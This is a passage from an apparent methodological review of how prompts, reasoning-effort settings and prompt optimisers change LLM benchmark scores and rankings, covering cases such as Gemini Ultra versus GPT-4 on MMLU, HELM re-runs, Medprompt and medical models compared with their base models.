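The step-by-step instruction can also interact with fine-tuning. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) had models sort 1,000 app update notes into seven categories. They measured performance by macro F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each category, then averages those scores equally, however rare the category.

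| GPT-4.1 Nano, macro F1 | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.440 | 0.710 | 0.270 |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 0.428 | 0.593 | 0.165 |
| With hand-written reasoning | 0.411 | 0.554 | 0.143 |
| With correct and incorrect reasoning | 0.341 | 0.649 | 0.308 |

Nowak and colleagues write that Nano's performance dropped strongly with CoT, but without fine-tuning, this happened mainly with the last variant, which shows the model both valid and invalid explanations. The simple step-by-step instruction lowered its score by only 0.012, and raised it by 0.009 on a second task, sorting product reviews. Scores for larger GPT-4.1 models changed by similarly small amounts on both tasks.

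The fine-tuned Nano lost much more, apparently because the new prompts differed from the one in its training data. The choice of measure makes this loss look larger. When Nowak and colleagues weighted categories by size, the model's score fell only from 0.865 to 0.858, so nearly all of the loss came from rare categories, two of which had 11 and 15 examples. A researcher who added the sentence to both models' prompts to treat them equally would cut the apparent gap from 0.270 to 0.165, mostly by lowering the fine-tuned model's score.

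### Irrelevant prompts and the effect of selection

Khan and colleagues report that expert roles raise accuracy by up to 44 points. That figure comes from Gemma3-12b on AQuA-RAT, where the model scored 23.2% with the step-by-step prompt, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It solved 85.2% of GSM8K problems with the same prompt, so the low AQuA-RAT score probably reflects a problem with format or extraction. The role prompt may have fixed that problem without improving the model's algebra.

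They also claim that role prompts beat the better of the two baselines in about two thirds of cases. For each open model they tried two roles in three positions, and reported only the best of these six prompts on each benchmark. If all eight prompts, including the baselines, were equally good, one of the six role prompts would still score highest 75% of the time. For three of the OpenAI models, they chose from 24 role prompts. The two-thirds figure is therefore no evidence that roles help, although some individual gains are too large to be luck.

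If selection can produce gains, an obvious control is to select among prompts that should be useless. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, using seven benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, science and story-based reasoning.

1. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote 24 prompts about tone, ritual, persona or formatting. The researchers told it not to mention the task or give advice such as checking the answer.
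2. A filter rejected any prompt that contained forbidden words. For mathematics these included "number", "calculate" and "proof".
3. The model under test answered training questions with each remaining prompt. The five best prompts went back to Qwen3.5-27B, which wrote 24 variations on them. The researchers repeated this step for three rounds.
4. They compared the top prompts on validation questions and tested the winner on separate test questions.

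They ran the whole search three times. For comparison, they tested PromptWizard, a program that optimises prompts using a description of the task, and seven general-purpose prompts, including zero-shot CoT.

| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks (%) | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | 43.8 | 35.9 | 49.4 | 59.8 |
| Best of the seven general prompts | 43.8 | 37.9 | 49.4 | 60.1 |
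| PromptWizard | 39.6 | 34.1 | 58.1 | 68.0 |
| Irrelevant prompt selected for each benchmark | 42.7 | 37.7 | 57.8 | 73.2 |

On the two small models, the selected prompts did no better than a general prompt. On the two larger ones, irrelevant prompts found by the search beat zero-shot CoT by 8.4 and 13.5 points. The test questions were separate from those used for selection, so these prompts did raise the scores. But the search could test up to 96 candidates against labelled answers, while the general prompts had no tuning.

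It is less certain what the selected prompts improved. With zero-shot CoT, Qwen3.5-27B solved 83.1% of GSM8K problems, fewer than the 90.9% that Pushkin and colleagues obtained from the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Something in the protocol probably lowered the general prompts' scores, perhaps the answer format, a token limit or the model's thinking mode. Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts made mostly of gibberish, with just enough English to specify the output format. On the science benchmark GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with these, 54.4% with readable irrelevant prompts and 41.1% with the best general prompt. The formatting instruction may explain most of the improvement.

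The prompts also transferred badly. On GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% with a prompt selected for that test and 14.2% with one selected for medical questions.

These results call for a stronger baseline than zero-shot CoT when testing a new prompt. PromptWizard beat zero-shot CoT by 8.8 points on OLMo-3-7B and 8.2 on Qwen3.5-27B, which would normally count as evidence that its task-specific instructions help. But irrelevant prompts did about as well as PromptWizard on OLMo-3-7B and 5.3 points better on Qwen3.5-27B. To credit a prompt's content, a researcher needs to show that the prompt beats an equally long search through prompts without that content.

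### Reasoning as a setting

None of the chat models that Pushkin, Cheng, Khan and their colleagues prompted was a reasoning model in the strict sense, and Khan and colleagues list the effect of role prompts on such models as an open question. In its 2024 documentation for reasoning models, OpenAI warned that CoT prompts may not improve performance and can even reduce it, as Vaugrante and colleagues report. The reasoning model o3 Mini, covered in the next section, gained little from better prompts. Researchers who add the step-by-step instruction to a reasoning model's prompt and present the result as the stronger baseline are going against OpenAI's advice.

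For these models, the important choice is usually how much reasoning to allow. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort setting from none to max, and OpenAI bills the reasoning as output. Increasing the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 open model, from 25 to 100 raised its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. If a hypothetical specialised system scored 78% on the same benchmarks, its apparent lead would be 10.9 points at the lower setting and 1.7 at the higher one, with the same prompt.

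*QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models in 48 configurations on 769 multiple-choice questions about quantum science, mostly at undergraduate level. Accuracy improved substantially when reasoning effort was raised from minimal to low. Raising it further brought more gains, but these shrank quickly as cost rose. A baseline with little or no reasoning can therefore be far weaker than one with a modest amount.

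Switching reasoning off is still useful in some experiments. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) points out that Qwen3 has a built-in switch for reasoning, so researchers can measure what reasoning adds within a single model. A model with reasoning off is also a realistic baseline for a product that must respond quickly or cheaply. But if the model reasons by default, most users never use the version without reasoning, and a system that beats only that version may be no improvement for them. Khan and colleagues recommend role prompts as a cheap alternative to reasoning models. To support that recommendation, they would need to compare their prompts with a reasoning model at low effort, which might also be cheap.

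Researchers commonly choose between two settings for a baseline. One is the provider's default. Nowak and colleagues write that fair comparisons evaluate models in their default configurations, and using the default at least prevents researchers from choosing a convenient setting after seeing the results. However, providers choose defaults partly for speed and cost, and a default may not be a single condition. GPT-5, for example, sends each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. Results reported for "GPT-5, default settings" in two papers may therefore come from different mixtures of these models.

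The other option is to run the baseline at the highest available effort. This suits a claim that a system can do something the backbone cannot, since a failure at low effort might only mean that the model stopped too soon. But it can be unfair to an efficient system. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the higher setting increased DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average answer from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. A specialised system that matched its accuracy with 5,000 tokens would show no accuracy gain over that baseline, despite using less than half the tokens.

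The default reasoning effort is the natural baseline for someone deciding whether to replace the model they already use. A test of what a method adds should run the system and its backbone model at the same effort, preferably at several levels, because a method that helps at low effort may only be making up for reasoning the model could have done itself. Equal effort settings still do not guarantee equal token use, especially when a system calls the model many times, as multi-agent systems do.

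## Leaderboards re-run with a different or optimised prompt

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on shared tests, usually with one prompt per test. Researchers can copy a baseline score from a leaderboard instead of running the model themselves, but that score was obtained with the leaderboard's prompt. Several groups have re-run leaderboard tests with other prompts to see how much the scores and rankings change.

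### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

In December 2023, Google's claim that its Gemini Ultra model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU led to a dispute about prompts. Google's report, *Gemini* (2023), compared Ultra's score of 90.04% with a previous best of 86.4%, which GPT-4 had achieved with five solved examples in the prompt. For Ultra, Google sampled 32 chains of thought per question and used their most common answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, it used the model's most probable answer without a chain of thought. Google used validation questions to choose the agreement threshold.

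A table in the same report gives both models' scores under both protocols.

| MMLU accuracy (%) | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7 | 86.4 | −2.7 |
| 32 sampled chains | 90.0 | 87.3 | 2.8 |
| Ultra with 32 chains, GPT-4 with five examples | 90.0 | 86.4 | 3.6 |

The mismatched comparison exaggerated Ultra's lead by less than a point. The bigger problem is that testing both models the same way did not settle which was better, because Ultra wins when both sample 32 chains and GPT-4 wins when neither does. Sampling 32 chains added 6.3 points to Ultra's score and only 0.9 to GPT-4's. Google's claim that Ultra was the first model to reach human-expert level on MMLU, which the benchmark's makers put at 89.8%, also holds only with the 32 chains.

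Two other comparisons in the report have the same weakness. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, Google claimed a lead of more than five points over the previous best model. It got that lead by comparing Ultra's majority answer from 32 samples (62.4%) with a single answer from GPT-4V (56.8%). With single answers from both, the lead was 2.6 points. On GSM8K, Google wrote that Ultra's 94.4% and GPT-4's 92.0% came from the same prompting technique, but its table lists a majority answer from 32 samples for Ultra and fine-tuning plus five worked examples for GPT-4.

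### Five prompts for the same leaderboard

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, made a more systematic comparison. They worked with HELM, a testing framework from Stanford University with public leaderboards, and ran six models on seven of its benchmarks. Three of these cover general reasoning, science and arithmetic (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K), and four are medical. Each model answered every benchmark with five kinds of prompt:

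- HELM's own zero-shot prompt, without CoT.
- The same instruction in a template from DSPy, a software library that treats a prompt as a form with slots for instructions and examples.
- The DSPy template with a request for reasoning before the answer, which makes it zero-shot CoT.
- A prompt with examples chosen by an optimiser called BFRS.
- A prompt with both instructions and examples chosen by a second optimiser, MIPROv2.

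BFRS stands for "bootstrap few-shot with random search". It leaves the instruction alone and looks for good examples.

1. The model answers training questions with the starting prompt. Where its answer is correct, the program saves the question, the model's reasoning and the answer as a possible example.
2. The program draws random sets from these saved examples, with at most three in each set here, and puts each set into the prompt.
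3. It scores every resulting prompt on separate validation questions and keeps the best one.

MIPROv2 collects examples in the same way but also searches for an instruction. A language model proposes candidate instructions from a summary of the dataset, some examples and the results of earlier trials. There are too many combinations of instructions and examples to test them all, so MIPROv2 uses a form of Bayesian search. It sorts past trials into better and worse groups, estimates how common each combination is in each group, and next tries one that is much more common in the better group. It runs most trials on a small batch of validation questions and periodically tests the leading candidates on the full validation set.

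One instruction MIPROv2 found for medical calculations tells the model it is an expert in a busy emergency room and adds, "The patient's life may depend on your accuracy." Neither optimiser used the test questions.

### Most of the gain came from asking for reasoning

Averaged over all six models and seven benchmarks, HELM's own prompt scored 60.5%, the plain DSPy prompt 61.4%, zero-shot CoT 66.2% and the optimised prompts 66.3%.

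| Average over seven benchmarks (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's prompt | 64.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 |
| Plain DSPy prompt | 65.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 73.2 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| BFRS | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
| MIPROv2 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

The optimised prompts also ask for reasoning, so the optimisers themselves added about 0.1 points on average. The examples they included made each prompt more than 1,700 tokens longer than HELM's, whereas zero-shot CoT added 164 tokens. Aali and colleagues also tried GEPA, a newer optimiser in which a language model uses records of earlier attempts to rewrite the instruction. They concluded that once a prompt asks for reasoning, the method used to produce it makes little difference, although optimisation can still help smaller open models.

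o3 Mini, the only one of the four that reasons by default, did best with the plain DSPy prompt. Some of its gain over HELM's prompt must come from the template. On GPQA, its score rose from 57.6% to 66.6% when the instruction moved into the DSPy template, with no request for reasoning. The same change lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash from 84.0% to 77.3% on GSM8K. The layout of a prompt can evidently matter as much as an instruction to reason, and its effect can go in either direction.

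Aali and colleagues also tested the effect of asking for reasoning alone, comparing three prompts with and without CoT while keeping the instructions and examples the same. They used MedCalc-Bench, where the model computes a medical value from a patient's notes.

| MedCalc-Bench accuracy (%), mean ± standard deviation over three prompts | Without CoT | With CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.9 ± 1.0 | 26.8 ± 0.2 |
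| Qwen3 4B | 8.7 ± 3.5 | 21.7 ± 1.0 |

Asking for reasoning raised both models' scores and made the choice among the three prompts matter much less. Two models and one benchmark are a small sample, but the result suggests an easy way to make a baseline more robust.

### Which rankings changed

When Aali and colleagues replaced each model's score on HELM's prompt with its best score on any prompt, one pair of the four commercial models switched order on each of three benchmarks.

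| Benchmark | With HELM's prompt | With each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini 77.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.6, o3 Mini 78.4 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.0, GPT-4o 81.1 | GPT-4o 90.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini 34.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35.3, o3 Mini 34.7 |

Only the GSM8K result is a clear reversal. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error on each score is about two to three points, so Claude's final leads on the other two benchmarks could be due to chance. Even so, o3 Mini's 13-point lead on MedCalc-Bench disappeared, because Claude gained more than 14 points while o3 Mini's score barely changed. Claude had looked much worse at medical calculation in the original ranking mostly because the prompt didn't instruct it to reason.

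The GSM8K scores are surprisingly low for models of this quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 83.3% with zero-shot CoT, more than seven points below what the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored in tests by Pushkin and colleagues. One possible cause is that Aali and colleagues capped outputs at under 200 tokens, which is tight for a worked solution to a problem with up to eight steps. If so, GPT-4o's advantage over Gemini may be partly that its solutions were short enough to finish, and the reversal might disappear with a higher limit.

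Even so, a paper that took GPT-4o's 81.1% from this table as its baseline would be comparing against a score that a different prompt could have raised by 9.6 points.

### A best score chosen afterwards

Aali and colleagues found that HELM underestimates models by 6% on average. They scored all the prompts on the test questions and took the best score for each model, which they call its "ceiling". Choosing a prompt on test data normally inflates the score, but the inflation here is small, since zero-shot CoT already beats HELM's prompt by 5.7 points and could have been fixed in advance.

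The choice of baseline matters more. HELM supports several kinds of prompt, and Aali and colleagues used one that does not ask for reasoning as the baseline for the others. They ran this baseline themselves where HELM's public leaderboard used a different set-up. The 6% therefore mainly measures what models lose without CoT, a loss Sprague and colleagues had found earlier for mathematical and symbolic tasks.

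Taking the best score afterwards also hides the cases in which optimisation failed. On MMLU-Pro, an optimiser lowered Llama 3.3's score from 68.5% to 56.5%. It had only 35 training and 35 validation questions. With 35 questions, a score near 68% has a standard error of about eight points, so a poor prompt could easily have scored best on validation. Someone who had adopted the optimiser's choice would have got 56.5%, but the ceiling for Llama 3.3 uses the score from a better prompt.

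In one case, Aali and colleagues made a comparison much like Google's. They point out that Qwen3 4B, with a prompt from MIPROv2, scored slightly above the far larger DeepSeek-R1 (78.4%) and close to GPT-4o (81.7%). The larger models' scores came from HELM's public leaderboard, where their prompts had not been optimised in the same way. The result shows that a small model can do well with a good prompt, but not that it has nearly caught up with the larger models.

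### A separate prompt for each model

Sadjoli and colleagues went further and made per-model optimisation part of the test itself. On an ordinary leaderboard, every model M answers each question xᵢ with the same prompt:

ŷᵢ = M(P_static(xᵢ))

The model with the highest average mark wins. Since P_static is the same for all models, only the model can change the score. In the alternative procedure, an optimiser F first produces a prompt for each model from training and validation data:

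P*(M) = F(P_static, M, training data, validation data)

The evaluator computes the scores as before, but with P*(M) in place of P_static. The winner is the best combination of model and prompt that the optimiser found.

They tested five models released in 2024, whose names they withheld for confidentiality. Models A, B and C are closed, while D and E are open and have 8 and 123 billion parameters. Three of the eight datasets were public (GSM8K, OpenBookQA and five subjects from MMLU), and the other five came from business software. In one of these, the model has to extract fields from delivery notes.

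The main experiment used TextGrad, an optimiser in which GPT-4o criticises the current instruction and suggests a revision. The program accepted a revision only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation questions. A second experiment, on the public datasets only, used a light version of MIPRO to choose instructions and examples together.

### What Kendall's tau measures

To measure how much the rankings changed, Sadjoli and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models. If no models tie,

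τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and 0 means as many pairs switched order as kept it. Here are the GSM8K scores from the main experiment.

| GSM8K accuracy (%) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt | 83.3 | 85.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Optimised instruction | 82.0 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 93.0 | 88.7 |

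Five models make ten pairs. Five pairs kept their order and four, including B and D, switched. D and E were tied at the start, which lowers one factor in the denominator from 10 to 9, so τ = (5 − 4) / √(9 × 10), or about 0.11.

The correlation averaged 0.23 over the eight datasets. In the experiment with optimised examples it averaged 0.36, over only three datasets. Sadjoli and colleagues call this a very weak correlation and recommend optimising each model's prompt before choosing a model for an application.

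With five models, tau is a coarse measure. Each pair of models that switches order changes it by 0.2, even if their scores differ by a single question. If two rankings of five models were unrelated, tau would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.41. The average of eight such values would have a standard deviation of 0.14 if the datasets were independent, so an average of 0.23 is not clearly different from zero.

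It is also unclear how much of the reshuffling comes from the prompts. The GSM8K test had 300 questions, so a score near 82% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. With the shared prompt, all five models scored within 4.3 points of each other, so a new set of 300 questions might have produced a quite different order with the same prompt. Sadjoli and colleagues did not measure this variation. They also ran each optimisation only once, and a second run might have produced different prompts and a different ranking.

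A more practical measure is how much a buyer's score would drop if they chose a model by its score on the shared prompt and then optimised the prompt for that model only. This can be calculated from the published scores for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Test items | τ | Leader with shared prompt | Leader's score once optimised | Best optimised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 0.11 | B | 89.7 | 93.0 (D) |
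| OpenBookQA | 500 | −0.11 | C | 95.8 | 97.2 (B) |
| Text-to-SQL | 56 | 0.00 | C | 67.4 | 72.6 (E) |
| Assistant routing | 158 | 0.95 | B and C | 89.2 and 88.6 | 89.2 (B) |
| Help documents | 61 | 0.53 | A and D | 82.4 and 81.6 | 82.4 (A) |
| Consultancy | 74 | −0.40 | C | 64.9 | 71.3 (E) |

The loss ranges from 0 to 6.4 points. On OpenBookQA, tau is negative, but the loss is only 1.4 points because nearly all the models answer nearly every question correctly.

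The two largest losses occur on very small tests. For Text-to-SQL, Sadjoli and colleagues also ran the final test on all 56 items in the dataset, including those on which they had optimised the prompts. For the consultancy and help-document tests, GPT-4o both suggested the instructions and graded the answers, so the optimised prompts may partly suit how it grades.

The table omits MMLU because its published scores after optimisation are identical to those for GSM8K. This is probably a copying error, since the scores match neither the tau that Sadjoli and colleagues report for MMLU (0.40) nor their statement that Model B came first.

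### Format problems behind the largest changes

Some of the largest gains had little to do with reasoning. Model D's GSM8K score rose by almost 12 points, and Sadjoli and colleagues show one of the responses that contributed. Asked how many trees a man has left, the model correctly worked out 91 but ended its response with "91 trees left after 10 years". The scoring script took the last number, 10, and marked the answer wrong. The optimised instruction told the model to highlight its final answer at the end, and the script then extracted 91.

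On the delivery notes, Model B scored 24.6% with the shared prompt and 73.1% with a prompt optimised for it. In the example given, it returned empty fields until the optimised prompt made it follow the instructions.

Optimisation could also create such problems. When the optimiser added examples to the MMLU prompt, Model E often answered all the example questions before the real one. The script read the first answer it found and so marked most of the model's responses wrong. Model C's score on GSM8K fell from 92.7% with randomly chosen examples to 82.3% with optimised ones.

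These cases weaken the argument that each model needs its own prompt, because a better script, or one clear sentence about the answer format in every model's prompt, might have removed much of the difference. But the cases also confirm that a shared prompt is not automatically neutral, since it favours models that happen to format their answers the way the script expects.

### The case for one plain prompt

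Evaluators disagree about what to do with these results. OpenAI, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI all favour plain instructions shared by every model, and the ARC Prize Foundation takes a similar approach in its policy on custom software, which a later section covers. The creators of HELM, as quoted by Aali and colleagues, defended shared instructions by arguing that models should not require "model-specific incantations". Most users will never run an optimiser, so a model that needs special wording to do well is defective for them, and a test with plain wording will reveal the defect.

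A published standard prompt also lets other people check a result. Epoch AI measured an average of 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, compared with the 65% claimed by its developer, Anthropic. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to evaluation settings but often cannot identify the cause, because published scores frequently come without the prompt and temperature.

The main objection to using identical wording for every model is that it can still favour some models over others, as the delivery notes show. Artificial Analysis tries to address this in scoring, by accepting reasonable variations in format when it extracts answers. This seems better than rewriting prompts, at least for questions with short answers.

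These evaluators also make exceptions for reasoning models. Artificial Analysis limits ordinary models to 16,384 output tokens but gives reasoning models as many as their developers allow. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that Epoch AI includes in its database, tells models to think step by step but omits that instruction for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models. Both exceptions are sensible, but they mean that "the same conditions" depend partly on a judgement about what suits each kind of model.

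A shared prompt also applies only to the models an evaluator runs. The results table in simple-evals lists OpenAI's models with a zero-shot CoT prompt, but other companies' models with the scores those companies reported and the prompt marked "unknown". It gives Gemini 1.0 Ultra 83.7% on MMLU and one GPT-4 model 84.7%. According to Google's report, Gemini scored 83.7% with five examples and 90.0% with 32 chains. The prompts are mismatched, as they were in 2023, but the mismatch now favours OpenAI.

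### The case for optimising each prompt

Sadjoli and colleagues consider the relevant score to be the one a company will get once its engineers have finished their work. A company that rejected Model B for reading delivery notes because it scored 24.6% would have missed a model that reaches 73.1% after a cheap, automatic search. Aali and colleagues report that even their most expensive search cost less than $10. They also cite hand-built methods such as Medprompt, covered in the next section, as evidence that a single fixed prompt can leave much of a model's ability unused.

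However, an optimised score depends on the optimiser and the labelled data as well as the model. If the optimiser fails, as it did with Llama 3.3 on MMLU-Pro, the result counts against the model. An optimiser may also suit some models better than others. Sadjoli and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o wrote the failed MMLU prompt in a style that Model E handled poorly, and they advise checking that the two models are compatible. A leaderboard would have to use the same optimiser, data and number of attempts for every model. Otherwise the developer with the longest search has an advantage, a risk that Aali and colleagues acknowledge.

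This policy is therefore better for choosing a model for one known task than for ranking models in general. The validation questions should then come from that task, and the original prompt should stay among the candidates in case the search finds nothing better.

### The case for reporting a range

Other researchers recommend reporting results for many prompts instead of searching for the right one. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) makes this case and, according to Aali and colleagues, shows that paraphrasing an instruction changes both scores and rankings. Sclar and colleagues (2024) studied changes in formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, and also recommended reporting a range of results. Although Aali and colleagues are interested in performance ceilings, they too want public leaderboards to show performance under several prompts.

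Their MMLU-Pro scores show how the three policies would report the same results.

| MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | HELM's prompt | Best of five prompts | Range over five prompts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 80.6 | 76.3–80.6 | 78.9 |
| o3 Mini | 77.1 | 78.4 | 76.1–78.4 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1 | 75.4 | 66.1–75.4 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 71.1 | 60.7–71.1 | 66.1 |

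o3 Mini narrowly leads with one plain prompt, but Claude leads when each model gets its best prompt. Their score ranges overlap, so these results don't justify ranking one above the other, but both models score higher with their worst prompt than the other two do with their best. A single column of scores could not have shown which of these differences depend on the prompt.

It is hard to decide which prompts to include, because there is no natural population of prompts to sample from and adding a bad one can widen the range. Two of the five prompts in this table do not ask for reasoning, and they account for most of the spread for Gemini and GPT-4o. With only the three CoT prompts, Gemini's range shrinks from 9.3 points to 0.1, and GPT-4o's from 10.4 to 3.5. Including prompts no competent user would choose makes a model look less reliable than it is, and the mean doesn't reflect the performance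 any user would see. Each added prompt also requires another run of the test, which matters most for long tasks with tools.

For a baseline in a research paper, the range of scores over a few sensible prompts is still the most informative of the three. If a specialised system beats its backbone with every prompt in the range, the exact wording hardly matters. But if it beats the backbone only with the weaker prompts, the paper has not shown that the system does more than a better prompt would.

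## Fine-tuned models against their own base models: medicine and essay marking

Developers who want a model for medicine, law or teaching often take a general model and train it further on material from that field. The natural baseline is the general model they started with, because the extra training is the only difference. If the model is open, anyone can run both versions. Even so, published studies have often compared a medical model with another company's model, or given both versions a prompt that suits the trained one.

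### Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4

In 2023, Med-PaLM 2, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with further training on medical data, had the highest score on MedQA. It correctly answered 86.5% of the test set's 1,273 four-option questions, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4, which had no further training on medical data, scored 81.4% with five solved examples in its prompt. The 5.1-point difference looked like the benefit of specialised training.

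Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, gave GPT-4 no extra training and changed its prompt.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | MedQA accuracy (%) | Med-PaLM 2's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Five fixed examples, answers only | 81.4 | 5.1 |
| Five fixed examples with reasoning by clinicians | 83.8 | 2.7 |
| Five fixed examples with reasoning by GPT-4 | 86.9 | −0.4 |
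| Medprompt, the researchers' full method | 90.2 | −3.7 |

The clinicians wrote their reasoning for Med-PaLM 2's prompts. GPT-4 did better with its own explanations, which were longer and more detailed. With those explanations and one call per question, its score differed from Med-PaLM 2's by 0.4 points, well within the sampling error of about one point. An ordinary few-shot CoT baseline would therefore have removed the whole apparent gap.

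Med-PaLM 2's score also involved a lot of prompting. According to Nori and colleagues, its developers tried several methods on each dataset and reported the best one, and many answers took 44 calls to the model. The original 5.1-point gap was therefore between a specialist model with elaborate prompting and a general-purpose model with very little.

### How Medprompt works

Medprompt combines retrieved examples, reasoning written by the model and a vote over shuffled answer options. The first two steps below happen once, and the other three happen for every test question.

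1. An embedding model converts each training question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have similar lists.
2. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. The program stores the question and reasoning if the answer is correct and discards them otherwise.
3. For a new question, the program finds the five stored questions closest in meaning and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning.
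4. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different random order each time.
5. The program returns the most common answer.

Shuffling the answer options counteracts GPT-4's tendency to favour certain positions. It also makes the five chains of reasoning more varied than in ordinary self-consistency.

Nori and colleagues added these techniques to a plain prompt one at a time. Reasoning raised MedQA accuracy by 3.4 points, while solved examples and the shuffled vote each added 2.2. They caution that these gains depend on the order in which they added the techniques. Retrieving similar examples probably contributed the least. Fixed examples with GPT-4's reasoning scored 86.9% and the full method 90.2%, so retrieval and voting together added 3.3 points. If voting accounts for 2.2 of those, retrieval added about one point.

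The researchers also set aside 20% of each dataset until the design was final, to avoid tuning their method on the test questions. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest.

The result does not show that medical fine-tuning is useless, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are different models. Nori and colleagues did not try Medprompt on PaLM 2 or Med-PaLM 2, which might have gained just as much from it. Medprompt is also a specialised system that needs a large set of labelled questions, an embedding model and five calls per question, so it would hardly count as an untuned baseline except in the sense of equal effort.

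Medprompt is not specific to medicine, however. On eight other tests, in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, it raised GPT-4's score by an average of 7.3 points over a zero-shot prompt. The gain on the medical tests was similar, at 7.1 points, so the method does not seem to supply GPT-4 with medical knowledge.

### A newer model with a plain prompt

Medprompt's lead lasted less than a year. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, on the same benchmarks. With a zero-shot prompt, it scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 78.9% for the original GPT-4. The paper lists Medprompt's 90.2% under GPT-4 Turbo, a November 2023 version of GPT-4.

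Memorised questions probably don't explain the result. The researchers built a new test from 275 questions in Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, held after o1-preview's training cutoff. o1-preview scored 98.2% in Japanese, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. The older model with Medprompt scored higher on the clinical knowledge part of MMLU, 95.8% to 93.6%, a difference of about six questions out of 265.

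Of Medprompt's three parts, only voting still helped the new model on every benchmark. The model already reasoned by default, and five solved examples lowered its MedQA accuracy, much as worked examples lowered Mathstral's on GSM8K.

### Medical models against the models they came from

None of these comparisons tested a model against its own base model. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) did this for seven open medical models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Developers had built each one by training a general model, usually a Llama or Mistral model, further on biomedical text. Most of the text came from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

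They compared each medical model with its own base model on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions: two versions of MedQA, two other medical tests and nine subjects from MMLU. They left out both versions of MedQA for Clinical-Camel-70B because its training data included MedQA questions, so there were 89 comparisons in total.

The researchers treated the prompt as a setting to choose separately for each model, as follows.

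1. They generated ten prompt layouts at random and added one written by hand. The layouts differed in details such as capital letters, punctuation and whether the options began with "(A)" or "[A]".
2. They drew ten random sets of three solved examples from the training questions.
3. They ran each model with all 110 combinations of layout and examples on up to 500 validation questions, and kept the most accurate combination. For zero-shot prompts, they compared only the 11 layouts.
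4. They ran the winning prompt on the test questions.

If a developer had recommended a complete prompt layout for its medical model, the researchers used that layout and searched only for examples. The models answered without CoT.

To decide whether a medical model had beaten its base model, the researchers randomly resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recalculated the difference in accuracy each time. They counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of those differences lay entirely on one side of zero, and counted any other result as a tie.

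The medical models won 11 of the 89 comparisons, tied 44 and lost 34 when each model was given three examples and a prompt chosen separately for it. The researchers then repeated the test with a shared prompt, whichever had worked best for the medical model. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they published for each model. In the "letter only" rows, the software forced the model to answer with one of the option letters.

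| Wins / ties / losses for the medical model | Each model's own best prompt | Medical model's best prompt for both |
|---|---|---|
| Three examples, free text | 11 / 44 / 34 | 21 / 57 / 11 |
| Three examples, letter only | 10 / 66 / 13 | 18 / 68 / 3 |
| Zero-shot, free text (six models) | 5 / 43 / 30 | 29 / 38 / 11 |
| Zero-shot, letter only | 15 / 61 / 13 | 29 / 55 / 5 |

In every row, the medical models did about as well as their base models or worse when each model had its own prompt, but better when both used the medical model's prompt. The change was greatest for zero-shot prompts with free-text answers. Meditron-7B, for example, beat its base model, Llama-2-7B, on none of the 13 tests and lost on four when each had its own prompt. When Llama used Meditron's prompt instead, Meditron won on ten and lost on none, although its own answers had not changed.

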